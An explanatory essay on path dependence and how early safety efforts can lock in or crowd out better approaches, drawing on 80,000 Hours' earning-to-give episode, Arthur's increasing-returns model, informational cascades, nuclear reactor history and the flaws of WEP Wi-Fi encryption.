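# When early safety efforts lock in or crowd out better approaches

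## What it means for an early safety effort to lock in or crowd out

The first people to work on a new danger usually find no settled terms, agreed methods or rules, so they have to create them while knowing less about the danger than their successors will. This often works out fine, but sometimes the first attempt stays in place after better ones exist, or uses up the money and people that a better one needed. Economists and political scientists study the general pattern as path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions.

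*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel, 2018), an article relevant to people who work on large-scale risks, argues that the advice to work on neglected problems has a hidden downside, because the fewer people a field has, the more each newcomer can change its course, for better or worse. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. In announcing the article, 80,000 Hours wrote that the first people to focus on a problem have disproportionate influence on its reputation, on who else joins, and on early decisions with long-lasting effects. Of the six kinds of accidental harm in the article, the two relevant here are "locking in suboptimal choices" and "crowding out".

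### Locking in

Locking in a choice here means setting a field on a worse course than it would otherwise have taken, one that people then find hard to leave. 80,000 Hours gives itself as an example. In its early days it promoted "earning to give". 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines this as taking a job that pays more than you would otherwise have earned and donating much of the extra to people who work on a problem directly. The staff thought this was a good option but weren't confident it was the best one, and they took the easy publicity anyway. After a *Washington Post* article and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, 80,000 Hours counted more than 10,000 visitors to its website in two weeks.

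By August 2014, 80,000 Hours was known mainly for advocating earning to give. Even many attendees at a conference in San Francisco, supposedly the people who knew the organisation best, saw it that way. According to *Our mistakes*, its public log of errors, this put off people who would otherwise have been interested. In July 2015 the co-founder William MacAskill tried to correct the impression in 80,000 Hours' *Only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term*. He had asked the team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long run. The four answers ranged from 10 to 20 percent.

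Why do such things stick? 80,000 Hours offers several reasons:

- Most people give a new group a moment's attention and keep their first impression.
- Journalists draw on what earlier journalists wrote.
- Terms are hard to change. (The staff would struggle to drop "effective altruism" even if they came to dislike it.)
- A stated view attracts people who already hold it.
- Managers find it hard to fire colleagues or abandon a strategy, including one they know to be bad.

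The first two of these mechanisms preserve a reputation, and the last preserves a way of working. With earning to give, mostly the reputation lasted, since the advice itself had changed by 2015.

### Crowding out

Crowding out happens before anyone has compared the approaches. When one group announces that it will work on a problem, others conclude that the problem is being handled. 80,000 Hours says that announcing its research into high-impact careers delayed others in effective altruism from starting a similar project. In its hypothetical example, a first-year medical student gives first aid to an injured pedestrian, and a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. The patient may end up worse off even though the student visibly helped.

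The article treats "resource diversion" separately. Money, staff and attention are limited, so a project that does good can still do net harm if the resources it uses would have done more good elsewhere. The two belong together because in each case an earlier effort prevents better work by taking something that work would have had, whether a budget or only the sense that somebody needed to act. Cinner, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Markets and the crowding out of conservation relevant behaviors*, discuss, for example, how market-based remedies for environmental damage may displace people's willingness to act together out of civic duty.

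In early 2020 an anonymous contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020) worried that 80,000 Hours had "kind of cornered the market" on career advice in the movement. That November, Omer and Sella Nevo announced a second general careers organisation in *Introducing Probably Good* (2020). They write that they had felt the need for one for a while and got in touch with 80,000 Hours after it published a list of gaps in the area. 80,000 Hours therefore seems to have delayed a second organisation rather than prevented one, though nobody can say how long the delay was or whether an earlier rival would have been any good. 80,000 Hours concedes that the opposite failure also occurs, when competent people spot a real gap but hold back because they assume that others have it covered.

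### Fragile fields, and AI safety

Neither harm is equally likely everywhere. 80,000 Hours regards global health as fairly safe, because it is large, respected and often measurable. It expects accidental harm to concentrate in "fragile" fields, those where one or more of these conditions hold:

- the field has no reputation or direction yet;
- feedback is poor, so people can't tell whether they are succeeding;
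- experts don't agree, the problem is hard to measure, and outsiders judge it by the people involved;
- another group stands to gain from publicising the field's mistakes;
- uncovering or spreading sensitive information can do harm;
- things are going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock will more likely hurt than help.

The first three items on the list bear most directly on lock-in. When a field has no direction, whoever arrives sets one, and without feedback or agreed experts nobody is well placed to notice that it is wrong. The list is based on practitioners' experience and judgement, not on a count of fields that went well or badly.

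80,000 Hours calls policy and strategy for advanced AI perhaps the riskiest problem it recommends. AI safety, the wider field, is the attempt to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of something their developers and users don't intend. (The effort to make systems pursue what people intend is called alignment.) Some people in the field do technical research, such as studying how training shapes a system's behaviour, testing systems for dangerous abilities, and trying to understand their internal workings. Others write company policies and laws. Much of the work concerns systems more capable than any that exist yet, so researchers often can't check whether a safeguard would hold. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would build AGI, roughly an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2030, and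 judged the work on the risks so far to be fairly limited. It shifted its focus towards the problem, partly because it saw a window of opportunity "before laws and norms are set in place" (*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). That is a reason to hurry, but a hurried choice is also most likely to last if it is made during that window.

### What lock-in is not

A choice is locked in when it persists because switching would take a lot of money or effort, or would be hard to coordinate, even when people know of a better option. Much of what people call lock-in doesn't fit this definition. The economist Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, uses the word more broadly, for any state that a system can't leave without an outside shock. He points out that such a state may be the best one available, so lock-in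 isn't harmful in itself.

An early safety effort can be badly wrong and still do no harm, provided that people drop it when they find out. 80,000 Hours made a similarly harmless mistake when it published a favourable interview about multi-level marketing, a sales scheme that a reader quickly described as ethically dubious. It took the interview down within the hour, and the mistake had no further consequences.

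A reasonable stopgap is a different case, because its users may have made no mistake. The economic historian Douglas Puffert describes the small coal wagons that ran on British railways until the middle of the twentieth century. When collieries began to own their wagons, the arrangement suited both them and the railways. It became a burden only later, when larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent, by one historian's estimate. So a stopgap can turn into lock-in, but the relevant date is when something better became usable, and it is a mistake to judge the first users by what came afterwards.

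Unpopularity is the least informative sign of all. That many people dislike a rule or a research programme is little evidence that a better alternative is waiting. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. He was right, but according to 80,000 Hours, he fell out with colleagues, the hospital demoted him, and its doctors gave up the practice for decades.

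### Four tests

A claim that an early safety effort did this kind of lasting harm needs four things to be true:

1. Influence: the early effort shaped what followed.
2. Alternative: a better approach was available, or the early effort was holding one back.
3. Persistence: the worse approach stayed after good evidence against it had appeared.
4. Cause: it stayed because of the early choice, and not for some other reason.

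The political scientists Andrew Bennett and Colin Elman (2006), in *Complex Causal Relations and Case Study Methods*, had already divided path dependence into causal possibility, contingency, the closing of alternatives, and constraints that keep things on the current path. None of these requires the path to be a bad one. The test of the alternative adds that requirement. The test of persistence is close to a question the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) asked in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which is whether economies stay with a wrong choice even when the knowledge that it is wrong is readily available. They doubted it, and their dispute with David is about whether anyone could have fixed the mistake at a worthwhile cost.

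Earning to give is a good test case, though it fits the definition less well than one might expect of an example offered by the people responsible for it. It meets the condition on influence, but people disagree about whether there was a better alternative. In August 2015, Peter Hurford responded to MacAskill's poll by suggesting, without much confidence, that the right share of the movement earning to give might be nearer 50 percent, or even 80. If he was right, the early emphasis on earning to give was not much of a mistake.

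Persistence gets a split verdict. 80,000 Hours reports that many people still take earning to give for its top recommendation. But the correction worked too well on somebody, because 80,000 Hours later found that its post on the subject had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". (When readers came to think, around 2017 to 2019, that the organisation cared about almost nothing but AI, the staff avoided a blunt denial for fear of overshooting again.)

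MacAskill lists several reasons why the misconception survived: the launch marketing, the staff's earlier belief that a large proportion of people should earn to give, and the fact that the idea is simple, memorable and controversial. Those last three qualities would have helped the idea spread whenever it had appeared, so only part of its persistence resulted from the early choice.

### The history that did not happen

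Influence and persistence can be checked against records of who adopted what and when the contrary evidence came out. The tests of alternative and cause depend on what would have happened if the early effort had gone differently, which is not recorded anywhere. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the standard reference is Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who has the standard treatment and lives four more years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but her doctors never learn this because they see only the outcome of the treatment she had. Medical researchers get around the problem by assigning treatments at random to many patients, but this isn't possible with the founding of a field, which happens only once.

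Estimates of what would have happened without an effort are unreliable even when the people involved can be interviewed. 80,000 Hours used to count the career changes it had caused. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at a grantmaking organisation, went back to some of the people behind the biggest successes in its 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. According to 80,000 Hours, she estimated that the review had overstated the effect by a factor of two. These people were describing their own recent lives, and it is much harder to say what a whole research field would have done.

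An alternative also tends to look better than it is when no one has had to make it work. QWERTY, the usual keyboard layout, is a famous example of a bad standard that survived, and early reports gave the rival Dvorak layout a dramatic advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind those reports were dubious. By Puffert's account, the ergonomic studies they cite put the gain at two to six percent at most, while the design expert Donald Norman put it at about ten. Comparisons can also be biased against the alternative. Engineers spent decades improving the light-water nuclear reactor, a design taken over from submarines, and one historian of technology argues that rival designs might have turned out better with the same attention. Comparing the designs as they stand today means comparing a developed design with undeveloped ones. David adds that people constantly patch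 the systems they are stuck with, which hides the drawbacks of the original choice because the patches look like ordinary progress.

An alternative to an early safety effort should count only if someone had proposed it, built it or was seriously considering it when the early choice was made or later defended. According to *Potential outcomes, causal inference, and virtual history* (2005), most contributors to a collection of historical what-ifs edited by Niall Ferguson followed a similar rule, keeping to actions that people of the time were actually considering. The rule excludes some true cases, since the worst crowding out would leave no trace of what it prevented, but it excludes far more alternatives that are only speculation.

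For the test of cause, the best opportunity comes when one suspected cause changes and the others don't. The coal wagons nearly provide this. Puffert, drawing on work by the historian Peter Scott, puts their survival down partly to the difficulty of replacing enough of them at once, and partly to regulations that obliged railways to carry the old wagons or compensate their owners. After the Second World War the state nationalised railways and collieries, and replacement followed quickly. So the first builders' choice of a small wagon was not enough to keep it in service; ownership and law did much of the holding. (Nationalisation also made coordination easier, so even this doesn't separate the two causes cleanly.)

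Different kinds of evidence are useful for different parts of the problem. A formal model can show that an inferior approach could win and stay, and under what assumptions, but not how often it happens. A case history can trace the steps from the early choice to the later outcome. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, argue that a single telling document can sometimes support one explanation and rule out many others, even without a large sample. They also warn that researchers who generalise from a few badly chosen cases can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Studies of lock-in are prone to this error because people choose the cases for how they ended. Counts over many cases correct for this by including the early efforts that people quietly replaced, though a count seldom reveals why any one effort lasted. Experimenters can run the same beginning several times with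 a different first move, which historians can't do, but they work with small groups over short periods, without the decades and institutions that make a real field hard to change.

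## Formal models: how an inferior approach can win and stay

A worse approach can win even if nobody makes a foolish decision. Economists and philosophers have shown this with small mathematical models in which people choose between options, and each choice changes what the next person faces. Depending on the model, the worse option can win because options improve as more people use them, because people copy one another without knowing one another's reasons, or because researchers stop collecting the evidence that would have changed their minds.

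### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and a journal version followed in 1989. In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses one of two technologies, A or B. Half are "R-types", who initially prefer A, and half are "S-types", who initially prefer B. But each technology becomes more valuable to new adopters as more people choose it, for instance because its makers learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns.

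| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s are what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. R-types prefer A at the start, so a_R is larger than b_R, while S-types prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S.

Only A's lead matters, that is, d = n_A − n_B. At first every R-type picks A and every S-type picks B, so the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Now suppose A happens to get well ahead. An S-type will give up B once a_S + s × n_A is greater than b_S + s × n_B, which rearranges to

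d > (b_S − a_S) / s.

Past that point both types choose A. Every new adopter widens A's lead, so no later S-type has a reason to choose B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short online derivation, identifies the decisive moment as the first time an S-type picks A against her own preference. There is a matching barrier on the other side, where everyone chooses B once d < −(a_R − b_R) / r. A coin-toss walk between two barriers eventually hits one of them with probability one.

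In Puffert's numerical example, each adopter gets 10 from their preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. The barriers are then at a lead of 20 for either technology. If 80 people have A and fewer than 60 have B, even S-types, who prefer B, do better with A. A's chance of winning is the distance from the start to B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers, which here is 20/40, or one half. If R-types' preference for A over B were twice as strong, B would need a lead of 40 to convert them, and A's chance would rise to about two thirds.

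With these numbers, the first adopter matters little. One adoption of A raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 52.5 percent, and the contest goes on for a little over 400 adoptions on average. If each earlier adopter added 1 to the payoff instead of 0.1, the first adoption alone would raise A's chance to about 71 percent. So an early entrant has a large influence only where the gain from each additional user is large compared with how strongly people disagree about the approach to begin with.

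Arthur concluded that even an observer who knew every preference and payoff couldn't predict which technology would win, because the winner depends on the order in which adopters arrive. He also found that a small subsidy to the losing technology does nothing once the process has crossed a barrier. Neither problem arises if popularity makes a technology worse, as happens when good sites for hydroelectric dams run out, because people then drift back to whichever option is behind and the market splits evenly. They may not arise either if the benefits of experience level off, since two technologies can then coexist.

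### When everyone picks the wrong one

In Puffert's numerical example, half the people would have preferred the other technology whichever one wins, so the winner can't be called inferior. Arthur's simpler model, in which all adopters are alike, does produce a clearly inferior winner. In it, technology A is worth 10 to an adopter, plus 0.1 for each of its earlier users, and technology B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each of its earlier users.

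The first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A, and no one ever chooses B. If everyone had chosen B instead, the payoff after 30 adoptions would have been 13, the same as with A, and everyone after that would have done better with B. The hundredth person would have received 33.7 instead of 19.9. The total payoff for the first hundred people would have been 1,885 with B, compared with 1,495 with A.

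A wins in whatever order people arrive, so chance plays no part in this result. A wins because the early users of B would bear the burden of developing it, while later users would get the benefit. This illustrates the political scientist Scott Page's point, in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005), that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Page also describes an effect that is closer to crowding out than to lock-in. Limits on budget, space or time can make history matter without any increasing returns, because one choice excludes another.

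In the same example, delay raises the cost of getting people to adopt B. At the start, a patron would have to compensate only the first 20 users, at a total cost of 63. After 100 people have taken A, a newcomer gets 20 from A, and the patron would have to compensate 54 people, at a total cost of about 435.

### Informational cascades

In Arthur's model, popularity makes an option better for the next person. In another family of models, popularity adds no value, and people follow the crowd only because they think others know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as the point at which a person's choice no longer depends on her own information. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar result the same year.

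Suppose a practice is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person gets a private signal that is right 60 percent of the time. She also sees what everyone before her did, but not their signals. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

The first person follows her signal. The second infers that signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, he tosses the coin. If the first two make the same choice, the third person knows that the first choice reflected a signal and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh her own signal, whatever it is, so she copies them. The fourth person learns nothing new from her choice, so he is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after him.

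The chance of a bad ending takes only a few lines to work out:

- Both of the first two choose rightly with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.48. (The 0.2 is a wrong signal followed by a lucky coin.)
- Both choose wrongly with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28.
- Otherwise, with probability 0.24, they split. Their signals cancel out, and the third person starts afresh.

The wrong cascade therefore wins with probability 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37 percent. The crowd is right the other 63 percent of the time, barely more often than one person alone, however long the queue. If 100 people had pooled their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below one in a thousand.

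A well-informed pioneer can make this worse. If the first person's signal is even slightly more reliable than everybody else's, the second person always defers to her, and everyone ends up relying on her signal alone. If her signal is slightly less reliable, the second person uses his own, and everyone from the third person on is better off. This is worrying for new fields, where newcomers often defer to the founders because the founders have thought about the problem a little longer. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that publishing weak evidence before anyone has acted can leave some people worse off, because it makes early choices less informative. For this reason, they doubted whether health authorities should always rush to publish uncertain findings.

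Cascades are fragile, though, because everyone after the first few adopters is only copying and adds no evidence. Public information that is less reliable than one person's private signal can be enough to make people use their own judgment again. Under increasing returns, by contrast, every adopter makes the winner harder to displace. So a cascade can explain why a field adopted an inferior approach, but it is a poor explanation for why the field kept that approach after good contrary evidence came out.

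In laboratory experiments, cascade theory predicts the behavior of groups fairly well and that of individuals less well. Kevin Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) reports that groups do waste information, much as predicted. Some people follow their own signal when the theory predicts they will copy others, which helps those who choose after them. But in one set of experiments, a signal that in theory was strong enough to break a cascade didn't always break it, so real cascades may be less fragile than the model implies.

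The most important assumption is that people see others' choices but not the reasons for them. In their later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) contrast this with a world in which everyone can see all the earlier signals and people eventually settle on the right choice. Because researchers publish their data, one might expect a research field to be safe from settling on the wrong one.

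### Research communities that agree too soon

Zollman gave a reason to doubt it in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper that uses a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The model could describe a group of doctors choosing between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she currently thinks is better, then updates her belief by the rules of probability, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

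Only doctors who prescribe the new drug learn anything about it, so if everyone loses faith in it at the same time, the evidence stops coming and nobody finds out that it was better. This can happen when all the doctors see all the results, because one unlucky run can discourage the whole group. If each doctor sees only the results of two neighbours, a few are likely to miss the bad news, keep prescribing the new drug and later persuade the others. In Zollman's simulations, the less connected groups reached the right answer more often but took longer.

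Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of conditions, at least 10,000 times for each setting. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1 percent and the old one's at 50. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the advantage of sparse communication shrank to under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups gained little from sparse communication. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group got the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the sparse group in all of them, but the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the sparse group took 1,977.

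So the effect needs a small community, little data per round, and options that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that people should worry about it less. In the abstract of a 2016 preprint, they had gone further, calling decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", but they left that line out of the published abstract. They point out that a group can avoid settling on an inferior approach without hiding any data, either by keeping some stubborn or curious members on the unpopular option or by demanding more evidence before dropping an approach.

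This reply is convincing about science in general, but less reassuring about new dangers. New fields tend to be small and short of feedback, so they may start out in the narrow range where the effect occurs. But the effect is strongest when the options are nearly equal, and then a wrong choice does little harm. In Zollman's original setting, a group that drops the better drug cures one fewer patient in a thousand. A large difference in merit with very little evidence about it is more worrying, and Rosenstock and colleagues did find that smaller batches of data make the effect stronger.

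Zollman's recent survey is more cautious than his early paper. He now emphasizes variety, which helps with hard problems but does little for easy ones. People can maintain variety in several ways, though most of them slow agreement. Individuals left to themselves may also explore unpopular options too little, because exploring them benefits the group but leaves the explorer worse off, a problem the early users of technology B also faced.

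### The objection: most of this is not a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history matters and deny that much follows from it. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, and use rival video recorder formats, VHS and Beta, to illustrate them. Suppose the two formats were equally good, and VHS won by luck. The outcome depends on history, but it has cost nobody anything, and this is the first degree. Suppose instead that Beta later turned out to be better in ways that no one could have foreseen. Buyers may regret their choice, but given what they knew it wasn't a mistake. That is the second degree. The third degree requires that people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better, had a workable way to get it, and still ended up with VHS. (They argue that VHS was not in fact the worse format.)

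Only the third degree is a remediable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because people who know about a loss can profit by preventing it. In the example with identical adopters, anyone who owned technology B and could foresee its payoffs would sell it below cost to the first 20 users and raise the price later. Arthur's result depends on his assumptions that nobody owns the technologies and nobody looks ahead. If getting everyone to switch would cost more than the switch is worth, staying with the current technology is the efficient choice, however much better the alternative looks.

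That last step makes the claim hard to refute, because whenever an inferior approach survives, one can say that the cost of organising a change must have been too high. The claim is also about markets, where an owner can profit from a better product. Nobody owns a definition or a testing method in the same way, so nobody can earn back the cost of promoting a better one.

According to Puffert, Paul David replied that the third category is incoherent on close examination and that Liebowitz and Margolis had misunderstood the issue. David had argued in 1987 that lock-in is sometimes interesting because it can happen too quickly, before anyone knows how well the different paths would turn out. On this view, imperfect foresight is the reason to study the problem. Puffert adds that David and Arthur already use "lock-in" to mean outcomes that no one can remedy. The two sides therefore disagree less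 than they seem to. Both accept that people can get stuck with something that turns out worse, and Liebowitz and Margolis deny only that this shows a market failure.

The degree can also change over time, as with the coal wagons, and Liebowitz and Margolis allow for this. An early choice made in ignorance is a second-degree case, but keeping it becomes a third-degree error once people know that a better option exists and that switching would be worthwhile.

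The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example in this dispute but hasn't settled it, because doubts about the Dvorak layout aren't evidence against David's explanation of how QWERTY won. He argued that typing schools and manuals taught touch-typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and more people then learned on those machines. Puffert says that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed this explanation. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did so at the time. QWERTY's history may well have been path dependent without doing much harm.

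### Testing the models on nuclear reactors

A more consequential case is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this design came to dominate nuclear power largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval programme, chose it before studies of the alternatives were complete. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research before it built the first civilian plant, at Shippingport, but was overruled. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. When a civilian market appeared, the rival designs were years behind.

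Arthur's mechanism is visible here, but it may be too weak to explain everything. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and a second cut it by a further 4 percent. A newcomer would then have started with a significant cost disadvantage of about 15 percent. But the gains from experience shrank quickly, and Arthur's model allows rivals to coexist once such gains run out.

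Much of the rest looks like a cascade. In 1963 General Electric promised electricity from its Oyster Creek plant at 60 percent below the cost that the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. By Cowan's account, European governments took the American orders as a sign that light water worked, and their willingness to abandon their own gas-cooled design encouraged American utilities in turn. Very little of this confidence came from experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. The promised savings turned out to be largely false, but by then the other technologies had fallen behind. The two kinds of model fit together in this case, because copying can build a lead and increasing returns can then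 protect it after the reasons for copying have gone.

The case also counts against the hope that sponsors will help the better option win, since they supported light water, which already had the lead. General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities fixed-price contracts and bore any unforeseen costs themselves. The American government subsidised reactors in Europe, but only types already tested in the United States. This was much the kind of support that Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a superior technology to provide.

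The evidence that light water was inferior is mixed. Cowan writes that it "is considered inferior", and he cites average operating records in which heavy-water reactors, the type that Canada developed, did better. But he adds in his notes that these averages don't allow for differences in regulation, and that light water looks much better in a comparison of country averages, because of Belgium and Sweden, though still not as good as heavy water. In a 1954 summary of cost studies, a light-water design was the cheapest, at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour. The most expensive design was 10.3 mills, but even this gap might be within the margin of error, according to the summary.

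Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit had it survived. Nobody can measure that benefit for rivals that were never developed to the same extent. On this evidence, the naval programme had a very large influence on what followed, but it remains unproven that a better alternative lost. Even if one did, the engineers of the 1950s couldn't have known it, so at that date it was at most a second-degree case.

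### From a model to a real field

Rosenstock and colleagues call Zollman's work "how-potentially" modelling. It describes something that might happen in a real community, which gives people a reason to check whether it does. The strength of that reason depends on whether the result holds when the assumptions change and whether the real community meets the model's conditions. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to real communities. The 37 percent figure comes from a model of a queue of strangers with signals of a certain quality, so it doesn't estimate how many safety practices are wrong.

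Mohamed Mabrok's *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) makes a broader claim, that the present body of scientific knowledge is almost certainly not the best that the same effort could have produced. It compares science to a walker who always takes the steepest way down and gets stuck in the nearest valley. Mabrok may be right, and his account of how training, funding and peer review favour established methods is plausible. But his formal version assigns a score to every possible scientific framework, including those nobody has thought of. No one can measure those scores, so the mathematics restates his claim without giving independent evidence for it.

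Models are more useful for deciding what to check. If an approach becomes more useful as more people use it, as with Wi-Fi encryption, where new devices have to work with old ones, Arthur's barriers are the place to start. If people adopted a practice because respected people had, and few of them could explain the reasons for it, a cascade is more likely, and publishing good evidence should shift it. If work on an alternative stopped after a few poor results, an investigator would need to find out how many results there were and whether anyone kept working on it.

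Page distinguishes processes in which the past affects each step from processes in which it affects where things finally settle, and he notes that researchers usually have evidence only for the first kind. Even if an early choice clearly shapes everything a field does for ten years, the field may still end up where it would have gone anyway.

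## Case histories from internet security: Wi-Fi encryption, password rules and TLS

Security standards make useful cases because it is usually clear when a flaw became known. People can argue for decades about whether a diet or a research programme was a mistake, but when someone breaks an encryption scheme, others can repeat the attack to confirm it. These histories also raise the question, missing from the formal models, of whether people with a weak standard would have been better off with none.

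### WEP, the first Wi-Fi encryption

WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy) came with the first Wi-Fi standard, 802.11, in 1997. Anyone with a radio can listen to a wireless network, and WEP's designers wanted to make this about as hard as tapping a cable.

To encrypt a packet, the sender's device takes a secret key, usually shared by the whole network, and a 24-bit number called the initialisation vector, or IV. The RC4 cipher expands the two into a keystream, a long run of random-looking bits. The device combines the message and keystream bit by bit using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It sends the result with the IV, which isn't secret. The receiver generates the same keystream and applies XOR again to restore the message.

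This is safe only while every packet has its own keystream. Suppose two messages, P₁ and P₂, go out with the same keystream K. An eavesdropper who XORs the two encrypted packets gets

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

and the keystream has cancelled out. If she can guess one message, say a standard login prompt, she can read the other. She also learns K, so she can decrypt anything else that uses the same IV.

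People rarely changed the key, so only the IV kept the keystreams different, and 24 bits allow just 16,777,216 values. In 2001 Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner calculated in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that a busy access point would use them all in less than half a day. If devices pick IVs at random, repeats come far sooner, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With N possible values, the chance of no repeat among n packets is about e^(−n²/2N), which falls to one half when n is about 1.18 × √N, or 4,800. The busy access point would send that many packets in about twelve seconds. Some network cards made repeats even more likely by restarting the count at zero each time someone plugged them in.

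WEP also failed to stop tampering. Each message carried a checksum, a short number computed from its contents, so that the receiver would notice changes. WEP's checksum, CRC-32, catches accidental errors well, but it is linear, meaning that c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y). To flip a chosen pattern of bits D in a message, an attacker can XOR D into the encrypted message and c(D) into the encrypted checksum. The receiver then decrypts an altered message with a valid checksum. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the full message. Borisov and colleagues described how to use this method to change a packet's destination address, so that the access point would decrypt the packet and forward it to the attacker.

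A longer key did not solve these problems. Several manufacturers sold a "128-bit" version with a 104-bit key, but an attacker could still collect the keystream for each IV in a table of about 24 gigabytes, whatever the key length. Later in 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a way to recover the key itself, and by 2007 other researchers could recover a 104-bit key in under a minute.

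Much of this was avoidable in 1997, which made part of WEP a third-degree error from the start, in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms. According to Borisov and colleagues, who cite a 1985 paper on the point, cryptographers already knew that a CRC was no defence against deliberate tampering. A keyed checksum, which an attacker can't compute without the secret key, would have prevented the forgery, and the specification for one, HMAC, came out in February 1997. American export rules explain the 40-bit keys in the original standard, but not the 24-bit IV or the choice of checksum. Those choices were probably made because designing a secure protocol takes expertise that network engineers don't normally have, and too few cryptographers looked at the design before it became a standard. Even afterwards, a copy of the standard cost hundreds of dollars.

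### Replacing WEP

A manufacturer couldn't fix WEP on its own. The standard allowed devices to reuse initialization vectors, so a receiver that rejected repeats risked cutting off equipment that followed the rules. A bigger obstacle was that many chips already on sale could run RC4 but not AES, the stronger cipher that the US government adopted in 2001.

Engineers therefore designed a stopgap, TKIP (Temporal Key Integrity Protocol), that old equipment could run after a software update. It keeps RC4 but mixes a new key for every packet and has a 48-bit counter, which in practice doesn't run out. Because the old processors had so little capacity to spare, the engineers designed the new message check, Michael, to provide only about 20 bits of security, or roughly one successful forgery in a million attempts. To compensate, an access point that detects two forgeries within a minute shuts down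 for a minute, which gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt the network.

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, began certifying products with TKIP in 2003 under the name WPA. The full replacement, based on AES, followed in June 2004, and from March 2006 new products had to support it to be certified. Martin Beck and Erik Tews published a limited attack on TKIP in 2008. The hardware already in use had thus shaped TKIP as well, though TKIP was a reasonable compromise and most of its designers knew it was temporary.

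WEP stayed in use after all of these dates. Starting in 2005, thieves broke into the American retailer TJX's network through a shop's Wi-Fi and stole at least 45 million card numbers. Canadian privacy commissioners later faulted the company for not moving from WEP to WPA within a reasonable time. The payment card industry banned WEP from new card-processing systems in 2009 and from existing ones after June 2010, nine years after Borisov and colleagues' paper.

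WEP meets the conditions of influence, alternative and persistence, but how much of the persistence came from the early choice is an open question. Hardware explains the design of TKIP better than it explains WEP's nine years of persistence. From 2003 many owners could have had TKIP as a free update, and plenty never installed it. New purchases also prolonged WEP's use. The Nintendo DS, a games console released in late 2004, could join only networks with WEP or no encryption, so owning one gave a family a reason to keep their whole home network on WEP. This was an example of Arthur's increasing returns within one household. At TJX, slow management seems as plausible an explanation as any other.

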